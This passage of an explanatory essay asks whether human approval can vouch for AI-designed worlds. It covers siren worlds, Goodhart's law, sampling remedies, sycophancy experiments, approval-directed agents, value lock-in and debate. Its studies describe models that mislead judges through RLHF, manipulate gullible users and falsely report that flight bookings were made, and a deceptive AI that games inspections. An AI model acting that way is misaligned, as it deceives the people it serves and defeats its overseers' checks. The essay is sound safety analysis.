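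Armstrong compares two superintelligences to argue that a world can seem good without being good. One looks after free people who are happy. The other has human-like puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, and an outside observer can't tell that it controls them. Both know the scale the observer will use to rate their worlds. Armstrong expects the one with the puppets to get the higher rating. Free people have better things to do than proclaim their happiness, and 6% of them would complain to the pollster, while all the puppets could be made to say they were happy.

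A commenter on the post suggests why a search would take this route. The closer a world is to perfect, the harder it becomes to improve, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy as before. Some invented figures make this concrete. An AI has 100 units of effort to divide between improving the island and improving its appearance. If it spends x units on real improvements, the island's quality is 10√x, which reaches 100 when x is 100. Each unit that it spends on appearance adds c points to the judges' rating, so the rating is

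10√x + c(100 − x).

For any c of at least 0.5, the rating is highest when the AI spends x = (5/c)² units of effort on the island. If c is 1, the AI spends 25 units on the island and 75 on its appearance. The judges then give the island 125 points, but its quality is only 50. If the AI had spent all 100 units on the island, the quality and the rating would both have been 100. An AI that maximises the rating therefore chooses the worse island, even if it has no malice.

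Armstrong relates his argument to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The island's approval rate might be a fair guide to how people's lives are going as long as nobody tries to raise it. A commenter on the post suggests that the evil AI is a case of "adversarial" Goodhart, in which someone games the measure. The worlds that nobody designed may be cases of "extremal" Goodhart, in which a measure that works over its ordinary range fails at the extremes.

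### Adding more checks

If people inspect more carefully, each check they add becomes another condition for the search to satisfy, because the inspection criteria include every check that people use. In Armstrong's example, inspectors score each world with a simple summary, run the survivors through automated checks, and then look briefly at the winner. The search will find a world that scores well on the summary, passes the automated checks and looks good to the inspectors. A second AI that helped the inspectors would add another condition of the same kind.

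Yudkowsky's device shows the same pattern. If its owner forbids explosions, his mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A designer might replace a regret button that counts silence as consent with one that people must press to approve. A dead owner's silence would no longer count as approval, but someone could hold a living owner's finger to the button.

A check can still help, to the extent that it reduces the return on the most effective fakery still available. In the invented example, suppose a new check makes faking half as effective, so that c falls from 1 to 0.5. The AI then gets its highest rating by spending all 100 units on the island. But if the check covers only the clinics, and the AI can still gain a point per unit by faking the schools, it will fake those instead and the island's quality will stay at 50.

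One commenter on the siren-worlds post proposes that the AI present its designs in an open format, so that examiners or other AIs could determine whether the inhabitants are really free. This would rule out Armstrong's puppets only if the examiners could recognise freedom in the design of a mind, and nobody has a definition precise enough for that.

Paul Christiano's proposal to define what is good through a hypothetical process had partly inspired the post. Christiano replied that it was unclear why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. His proposal used brute-force search only to find descriptions of physics and of human brains, not to look for good worlds. Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, whereas an excellent evaluation requires people to have largely worked out how to specify their values. If Armstrong is right, the search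 is likely to become powerful before the evaluation does.

### Settling for an acceptable world

Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. People could set a standard for a really good world and choose at random among the worlds that meet it. Siren and marketing worlds are rare and are chosen only because they score so high, which gives them no advantage in a random choice.

In the comments he illustrates this with made-up rates, in which 1 in 10^100 possible worlds is acceptable and 1 in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. Someone who samples N worlds at random should then expect N/10^100 acceptable ones and N/10^120 deceptive ones.

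| Worlds sampled | Acceptable worlds expected | Deceptive worlds expected | Chance of at least one deceptive world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^101 | 10 | 10^−19 | 1 in 10^19 |
| 10^110 | 10^10 | 10^−10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10^120 | 10^20 | 1 | 63% |
| 10^122 | 10^22 | 100 | Almost 100% |

A sample of 10^110 worlds should contain about ten billion acceptable worlds and almost certainly no deceptive one, so even picking the highest-scoring world should be safe. In a sample of 10^122 worlds, the highest-scoring one will almost certainly be deceptive.

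A commenter objected that acceptable worlds outnumber deceptive ones by 10^20 to 1 whatever the size of the sample. This is true, so if people take the first world that meets their standard, as a commenter called Lumifer had suggested, their chance of ending up with a deceptive world is about 1 in 10^20 however long they search. Armstrong agreed that this method was better than picking the best of a sample.

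Another objection is that the highest-scoring world might still be the best choice. People design their criteria to track what is good, so even if the top-scoring world isn't the best one, there is no obvious reason to expect it to be worse than a random world with a lower score. Armstrong replied that effort put into one thing is not available for another. If people want apples but their criteria count bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

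The invented example of the AI's 100 units of effort shows when each side is right. Suppose judges accept any island they rate at 90 or more, and someone picks at random among the acceptable ways to divide the effort.

| Points per unit spent on appearance (c) | Quality of the island with the highest rating | Average quality of a randomly chosen acceptable island |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | About 80 |
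| 1 | 50 | About 67 |
| 2.5 | 20 | About 67 |

Choosing the top-rated island is better than choosing at random when appearances are hard to fake, but worse when they are easy to fake. In the second case, a random choice still yields a quality of only 67, when 100 was available.

No evidence supports the rates in the sampling calculation. Armstrong guesses in his post that people would have to examine at least a trillion worlds to find good ones, while the figures in his comment require about 10^100. If deceptive worlds were more common than good ones, taking the first world that passed would usually be a disaster. One commenter gives a reason to fear this. Many possible futures contain an AI that its designers got slightly wrong, and such an AI might well build a world that looks like a siren or marketing world. If these AIs are more likely than sound ones, there may be too many deceptive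 worlds for a random choice to be safe.

Nobody could carry out the sampling either, since 10^110 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80. Armstrong also suggests a more practical search, in which people consider 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future. These lead to 2^25 worlds, or about 34 million. If these worlds were random draws at his rates, the chance that even one was acceptable would be about 3 in 10^93. The method can work only because people choose decisions that they believe matter, which should make acceptable worlds far more common than in random draws.

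Realistic decisions can make deceptive worlds more common too. A commenter imagines that one of the 25 decisions is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, which would use the money to build an AI that cares only about making paperclips. That AI will exist only if the inspectors like the future that contains it, so it has a reason to fill that future with things that will persuade them. If they look at a picture of a random street, they may see a billboard with a convincing argument for building the AI and instructions for doing so. An inspector who follows the instructions would build the AI before making any of the 25 decisions. Armstrong's post excludes such cases by assuming that none of the AIs is trying to score well on the inspection.

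An AI that chooses what to show people doesn't draw worlds at random, so the share of deceptive islands among all possible ones doesn't tell the pollster how often this AI would produce one. Similarly, hardly any of the ways to put ink on paper make a convincing forged banknote, but that rarity doesn't protect someone who is buying from a forger. Armstrong concedes that settling for an acceptable world gives no protection against an evil AI, which could ensure that every acceptable-looking world it offered was a siren world.

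Lower standards give some protection against an AI that isn't malicious, because an AI that only has to reach a threshold has no incentive to push approval higher. But it may still reach the threshold in whatever way takes the least effort, and when good appearances are easy to produce, that might mean doing nothing for the island.

### When being good is the easiest way to seem good

Some of Armstrong's commenters think he underestimates how closely good things go together. An engineer who asks an AI for a fast, efficient and durable car, but forgets to mention aerodynamics, won't get a brick-shaped one, because it wouldn't be fast or efficient. Similarly, a society with freedom, education, fairly shared wealth and sexual equality would probably have little crime even if nobody had listed low crime among the criteria, and an AI would have to do extra work to produce a crime wave alongside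 those qualities.

The car's speed is hard to fake, because someone can drive it round a track and air resistance will slow a badly shaped car whatever its maker claims. Armstrong doubts that liberty is as hard to fake. A free population behaves unpredictably, and an AI with more control over how people look and act can present a more attractive world. If the AI can make people look freer by taking away their liberty, searching for the best appearance will lead it to do so.

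The optimists' reply works best where judges can check a result for themselves and faking it convincingly would be harder than achieving it. A resident of the island who couldn't walk in year zero and walks to work in year thirty is unlikely to be wrong about whether she can walk. If the AI can't alter her memory or senses, curing her is probably the easiest way to convince her that she is cured. The reply is much weaker for a poison that will reach the island's wells in year sixty, or for what happens to people the residents never meet. Its strength also depends on how capable the AI is. Greater ability makes it easier both to run hospitals and to produce false records, and nobody knows which would become easier faster.

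One commenter on the siren-worlds post suggests a test in which people write down everything they want from a world, give the AI only half of the list, and see how often its proposals satisfy the other half. If islands designed for good clinics and schools usually turned out to have honest courts as well, the optimists would have some evidence. But the test assumes that the AI can't guess the hidden half, and an AI that has read the islanders' newspapers for thirty years probably could.

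## What experiments show about AI systems that seek approval

The example of an AI dividing 100 units of effort between improving an island and improving its appearance used invented figures, and the result depended on how much effort it took to improve appearances. Nobody has measured that for a society, but researchers have measured something similar for exam answers, chatbots' advice and political arguments. Much of this work concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users, flatter them or validate their behaviour when criticism would be more useful.

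### Convincing answers and correct ones

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared language models before and after RLHF, the usual method of training on human preferences. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Another wrote programs to solve coding problems. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option of running it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and were not told whether the model had been through RLHF. The researchers could check every verdict, because readers without a time limit had already settled the correct answers and each program was run through about 34 tests.

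RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but judges approved of their work more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by a model of general user preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, rewarded by a model of judges' verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
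| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

After training, judges in the second row did worse than a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time. The last column corresponds to P(pass | bad) in Bayes' theorem. Even if judges in that row had approved every correct answer, their approval would have multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only 2.4 before training and 1.5 afterwards.

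The reading model learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests judges were likely to try. The researchers had trained it by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests, rather than with human ratings, because judges in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

These models were small, and a judge with much more time to read the passage would probably have done better. The questions also had known answers, so researchers could identify the judges' mistakes. An existing method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models, which nobody had trained to mislead.

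### Users who are easy to please

Wen's judges were all paid to find the right answer. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes have more varied reasons for liking a reply, and a model might learn to treat them differently.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In another, they asked a chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see this. After training, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence when this won good ratings. The booking chatbot said it had made the booking, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

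The therapy chatbot learned this behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It identified these users from background descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and gave everyone else sensible advice. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. On the island, 2% would be 2,000 people. They would be among the 94% who approve, because the AI would have chosen them for being easy to please.

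The researchers tried two fixes. Adding safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers had written the signs of gullibility into the users' descriptions, so gullible people may be harder to identify in real use.

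In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including a new reward signal from users' ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its checks before launch measured it. The model did well in standard evaluations and in an A/B test that compared versions by the ratings, preferences and usage of a small group of users. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and later restored the previous version.

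This is the closest thing here to an approval test of a real product, and the update passed. But OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much users liked the update or how much each change contributed. The company now says it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B test looks good. OpenAI's first statement said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a vulnerable minority of 2% would have been 10 million people.

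### How people rate a flattering adviser

Reddit has a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 11 language models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of such support. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of flattering replies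 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more, and many called it objective, fair or honest. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so their results don't show that people would have been better off without a chatbot. A neutral comparison was difficult because readers often took neutral replies as support. The participants also reported what they intended to do, but the researchers didn't check whether they apologised.

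In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), each of 1,500 participants faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet its users moved away from their initial leaning, which brought the choices of people who had leaned opposite ways closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, using it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

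When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this moderating effect shrank, but people still didn't become measurably more extreme than those who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

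The two studies can both be right. A chatbot that takes your side in a quarrel can leave you less willing to apologise than one that criticises you, while a chatbot that flatters you about an investment may still mention a risk you had missed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people discussed conflicts, and a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more than one with a neutral chatbot did. Some of the apparent harm from sycophancy in Cheng's experiments may therefore be a benefit of the critical chatbot.

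### Ratings that stop responding to quality

It matters for the approval test whether people's ratings would expose a bad adviser. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of standing instructions. One told it to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one added nothing, and two asked for mild or strong sycophancy. They tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

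| Instructions | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect, relative to accuracy first | Satisfaction, relative to accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| None added | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mild sycophancy | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strong sycophancy | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People gave the most accurate version the lowest ratings. They rated the other three about equally, although one was right 60% of the time under pressure and another was right only 9% of the time. A tester who had only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the 60% version to the 9% version.

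One weakness of the comparison is that accuracy and ratings came from different tasks. People who discussed the four-day week never saw the model give up a correct answer. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its tendency to agree, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone. If so, an accurate but more tactful version might win their approval.

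People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, and this rate didn't differ significantly between versions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions either, though the task may have been too easy to show a difference. The accuracy-first instructions partly remedied sycophancy, raising accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82% while hardly affecting scores on a general knowledge test without pressure. A developer guided by user satisfaction would still have had a reason to remove them.

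However, more flattery doesn't always win more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People seem to prefer some agreement to none, but ordinary chatbots may already agree as much as most people want. If so, an AI that maximised approval would flatter people only up to a point, and would need other ways to raise its ratings further.

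An AI can also win approval by lowering people's opinion of the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or use no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by other people. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and they spent no less time with others. But the chatbot had slightly changed the approval test, because people would now be comparing it with friends and family who seemed a little less satisfying.

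People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, with the averages more than two standard deviations apart. Cheng's participants, by contrast, often called a flattering chatbot fair. The pollster might therefore learn more by asking residents whether the AI ever tells them they are wrong than by asking whether they approve of it. However, an AI that knew the question in advance could game it by occasionally contradicting residents on trivial matters.

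### True examples that mislead

Agreement can also mislead without flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a chatbot that chooses examples to fit what the user already believes. Even someone who reasons perfectly will go wrong if she assumes that the examples are typical.

Suppose a hidden rule allows every whole number from 1 to 100, but a woman guesses that it allows only even ones. She asks a chatbot for five examples, and it gives her 8, 22, 46, 70 and 94. All five satisfy the rule. She assumes the chatbot drew them at random, so each number had a 1 in 50 chance if her guess is right and a 1 in 100 chance if the rule allows everything. Each example therefore doubles her odds in favour of her guess over the true rule, and all five together multiply them by 32. Five random examples would have included at least one odd number 97% of the time, which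 would have shown her that she was wrong.

The paper's experiment had people try to discover a rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. People learned more from random examples, some of which contradicted their expectations. Similarly, a resident of the island who thinks its clinics are excellent and asks the AI for examples could hear about five excellent clinics and become more confident in a false belief.

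This result seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that accuracy improved. Their chatbot could offer facts and arguments that people had missed, whereas someone looking for a hidden rule depends heavily on seeing examples that don't fit her guess. That difference may explain why the results diverge, though no experiment here tests it.

### Changing people's minds

An AI could win over the island's 6,000 dissenters only by changing their minds, not by agreeing with them that the island is bad. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue for positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters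 helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win £1,000.

The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

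The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it, but it still persuaded people as well as the best human group in the study.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims that each side made. The more claims a persuader made, the more opinions shifted, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. If the islanders are no better at detecting false claims, a false defence of the hospital closures could persuade them as well as a true one if it made enough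 claims.

The AI could also influence what people did with their money. After talking to it, participants gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers raised donations by only 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinions didn't last. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous after about four and a half months.

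So a single conversation in year twenty-nine would probably have little effect on a poll in year thirty, but one on the eve of the poll could have much more. The participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger for pay, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. The study shows what an AI can do when told to persuade people, but it does not show whether training for approval alone would produce the same behaviour.

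### From a conversation to an island

Someone might argue from these experiments to the island as follows:

1. Selecting for approval can raise approval without raising quality.
2. Judges often fail to notice when this has happened.
3. An AI can change what judges think of its own work.
4. The change can last, or the AI can renew it, until the poll.
5. All this would still hold when the judges live in the result and the result is a whole society.

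The evidence for claim 1 is good where people must judge quickly or can't see the consequences. It comes from Wen's experiment on exam answers and programs, and from the shoppers, described earlier, who regretted trusting their chatbot. Nobody has shown how far the claim holds when the consequences are plain, as they would be to the resident who can walk again.

Support for claim 2 depends on what people have to notice. Participants were poor at spotting false claims in conversation but good at recognising strong flattery when asked about it. The islanders would also have thirty years rather than three minutes, and some would use that time to check. They could talk to one another, whereas most of these experiments tested people one at a time. Those conversations might expose a false story, or they might spread it to people who had never spoken to the AI.

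Claim 3 has direct support only on a small scale, from the reading model that generated arguments for its own answers. The debates about British policy show that an AI can change political opinions, but the AI was never defending its own actions. People may be more suspicious of an AI when it praises how it governs, or they may trust it as they trust its medical advice.

Claim 4 remains largely untested. The longest exposure to a chatbot in these studies was three weeks, and the longest follow-up was ten months after a short conversation. If an AI talked to residents every day, its influence might build up, level off or provoke resistance. The fading effects of single conversations don't show which would happen, and none of these studies has followed a child who grew up with such an AI.

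No experiment tests claim 5. The judges in these studies rated an answer, an adviser or a policy, but they didn't live in a world that the AI had made. An island offers more chances both to discover a bad result and to hide one, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

The experimenters could tell when approval had diverged from quality because Wen's team had an answer key, and most of the others had a comparison group randomly assigned to a different chatbot or to none. The pollster has no answer key and no such comparison group.

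## Asking other judges: earlier, unaffected, assisted or idealised people

Without correct answers to check the poll against, the pollster could at least look for better judges. One option is the residents of year zero, who had never read the AI's newspapers. Another is the people the residents would have become if the AI had left the island alone, because it would have had no part in forming their tastes. Present residents could also vote again with help from a second AI, or the pollster could turn to wiser versions of them, who might notice what they now miss. Most of these judges can't fill in a questionnaire, so someone would have to predict their answers.

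### The people of year zero

In Paul Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents, the judgment comes before the action. He describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't have to ask him each time, so Hugh can supervise far more decisions than he could make himself.

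Hugh's judgment limits what such an AI can achieve. In chess, it plays the moves Hugh would think are good, so it never makes a sacrifice whose point he couldn't see even after long thought. Suppose that in year zero the AI had found a cure for the island's hereditary heart disease, but no doctor there could follow its reasoning. The cure would have to wait until someone could, and patients would die in the meantime, though the same delay would protect them from a supposed cure that was useless or dangerous.

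Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, staying put 0.999 and a fatal crossing 0, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now has 0.999, so Arthur stays put.

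One attraction of the idea is that many mistakes would be harmless. If Hugh is bored and rates everything carelessly, Arthur works carelessly too, and Hugh will probably notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal for the whole island would have a reason to hide the mistake from him. Hugh can also change his mind, because Arthur goes by what Hugh would say at the time of each decision.

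Arthur has nothing to gain from changing people afterwards, because the sailor's later indifference to boats can't improve Hugh's rating of the plan to fill in the harbour unless Hugh foresees and welcomes it. But the rating depends on how the plan looks to Hugh. A critic pointed out that a search through every possible sequence of actions would find one whose description alone would brainwash Hugh. The usual answer is to have Hugh rate single actions instead of long sequences, and to keep him more capable than the process that proposes the actions. He would need help from earlier AIs to stay more capable, so this answer already relies on assisted judges.

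The imaginability problem remains. Comparing two actions is easier than comparing two whole islands, but Hugh still judges each action by the results he can foresee, and in year zero he knows less about life on the rebuilt island than its residents do in year thirty.

An AI could also rely on earlier people by scoring everything that ever happens according to the values they held at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this initial reward. In their model of people whose minds change, it is the sum

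Σ R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1); m(0)),

where m(0) is the person's state of mind when the AI begins. The hope is that an AI which ignores later changes of mind will have no incentive to cause them.

This works for Bob if he starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories, because his original scores of 10 for inaction and −100 for influence then apply throughout. It fails if a friend has converted him before the AI arrives.

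| Bob's state of mind at the start | Leave him alone for three steps | Influence him for three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced | −300 | 300 |

In the second row, the AI keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist. If he recovered, it would convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob for his values again every year might not free him, because he could repeat his earlier answer for as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist. A therapy chatbot could harm a patient in a similar way by continuing to encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he endorsed at the start, even if he would have come to question them by himself.

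Holding the AI to the values of year zero would be worse for a whole society. Suppose most islanders believed then that girls should leave school at twelve. By year thirty almost everyone might reject that view after long public argument, but the AI would still be keeping older girls out of school because the islanders had once wanted it.

Initial reward can even give an AI a reason to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. By his original values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there for the rest of his life, even though he would hate being a poet and would score every step of that life at −10.

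A defender could say that Derek accepted this risk, since he wanted to write whether or not it made him happy. That reply is fair on the day he starts but much weaker after twenty miserable years, when he wants to stop and the assistant is sacrificing him to the ambition of a younger self who no longer exists in any useful sense. A vote in year zero that bound the islanders for ever would likewise sacrifice them to what their earlier selves wanted.

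### The people the islanders would have been

People's values also change without AI. An AI could therefore judge year thirty by the values that the islanders would have held in year thirty if it had done nothing. The natural-shifts objective of Carroll and colleagues does this. At each step, it takes all the states of mind that the person might have reached without the AI and weights each state's score by its probability:

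Σ over t, Σ over m, of P(m(t) = m | the AI does nothing) × R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1); m).

Take Bob again, starting as a conspiracy theorist. Without the AI he would recover after one step, so his influenced self scores the first step and his natural self scores the other two. Over three steps, the AI does best under natural shifts by showing him one more conspiracy theory and then leaving him alone, which earns 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Under initial reward, it would have kept him a conspiracy theorist for good.

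The islanders could use this method to discount changes that the AI had caused. The sailor's love of boats would still count in year thirty if, without the railway, nobody would have stopped sailing, but it would count for less if most young people would have taken up football anyway.

The calculation needs a no-AI baseline, and "the AI does nothing" is clear only in a model. If an AI that already runs the clinics did nothing for a day, people would die. The pollster could instead imagine that nobody ever built it, but then the mainland company that supplied it might have sold the island a different one. Or the island might have stayed poor, and half its people might have emigrated by year ten. Each baseline produces different people with different values. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, and think designers should be most cautious about influencing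 people where it is hardest to define.

Many islanders have no counterpart on the baseline, because almost no one under thirty would have been born without what the AI did. There is no fact about what a twenty-five-year-old woman would have valued on an island where she never existed. The pollster could ask what the young people on that island would have thought, but then strangers would be judging her life.

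The people of a neighbouring island without an AI might serve as a rough substitute. Unlike an imaginary population, they could tell us what they think of the railway and the missing elections. But their island may always have been richer or more religious. It may also have changed because of the AI next door, for instance by taking in the islanders who left.

A baseline can be bad even when it is perfectly known. Suppose that without the AI a newspaper owner would have spent thirty years turning the islanders against a religious minority. Under the natural-shifts objective, that hatred would count as a "natural" change in their values, because "natural" only means that the AI didn't cause it. Carroll and colleagues also point out that an AI following this objective wouldn't try to help people become better than they would have been anyway. A good teacher changes what her pupils care about,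 and many people would want an AI tutor to do so too.

The baseline doesn't help Derek either. Left alone, he would never become a poet, so he would never come to hate poetry and would keep his ambition. His assistant would therefore push him into it under natural shifts, as it would under initial reward.

Judges from the baseline avoid one part of the manipulability problem, because the AI can't win their votes by changing the real islanders' values. The AI could still influence the verdict if it were the one predicting what these judges would have thought. They are also no better than the real islanders at imagining alternatives. They have never lived on the rebuilt island, and may dislike it only because it is strange to them.

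### Residents with a critic at their side

Real people have an advantage over imaginary ones because they can answer questions, and AI could help them to judge. In debate, a method AI safety researchers have proposed for this, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge. They take turns to speak, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. Each system gains by pointing out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them herself.

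Debate can turn a question that nobody has time to check into one that takes a minute. Suppose the island's AI says that 3,000 people died in year four, and a rival AI, the critic, says that the figure is too low. The register of deaths has 1,024 pages, far too many for the judge to count. So the debate goes like this:

1. The island's AI divides the register in half and gives a total for each half. The two totals must add up to 3,000.
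2. If 3,000 is too low, at least one of the two totals is too low as well. The critic picks that half.
3. The AI divides the chosen half again, and they repeat the procedure.
4. After ten divisions a single page is left, and the judge counts the names on it.

A judge who checked one page at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching an AI that had lied about a single page, whereas the critic leads her straight to that page. The method works because a false total must contain a false part, and because the judge can check the last part herself.

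This method fails if the AI has already altered the register, because the judge would then be counting names in a false record. The critic must also know where the lie is. If the island's AI defends the hospital closures with a statistical model containing ten thousand assumptions, the critic might be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the faulty assumption, and so have nothing simple to show the judge. Two copies of the same system might also learn to cooperate, although rewarding only the winner gives each a reason to expose the other.

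How much a debate helps the judge depends largely on whether the truth is easier to argue for. Suppose the honest side's chance of winning follows the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use to model choices between two answers. If the debaters are equally skilled and arguing for the truth gives a one-point advantage, the honest side wins 73% of the time. With the same advantage, it wins only 27% of the time if the dishonest side is two points more skilful. If arguing for the truth gives no advantage, equally skilled debaters each win half the time, and the judge does no better than chance.

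In the experiments on British policy, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which is a reason to worry about the last case. But the AI in those experiments had no opponent to point out its false claims. It also lost its advantage over practised debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so debate rules should probably limit both sides to the same short length.

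Unlike the other judges, assisted residents would also get some help imagining alternatives. A critic that wins by naming a better island has a reason to search for one, and might tell a grateful heart patient that the AI could have eliminated heart disease. The island's AI would have a reason to point out if an alternative was impossible or had terrible side effects. But neither could tell her what it is like to share moods with her neighbours.

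Debate is weakest where the judge's own standards are in question. If the AI has taught two generations that elections cause nothing but quarrels, both debaters will be arguing before judges who already believe it. The critic could explain where that opinion came from and describe what elections once did for the island. A resident who hears this may change her mind, or she may say that she knows the history and still prefers quiet. Either answer deserves more weight than the one she would have given before the debate, but the AI has still shaped the standards she uses to judge.

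### Fred and the diamond

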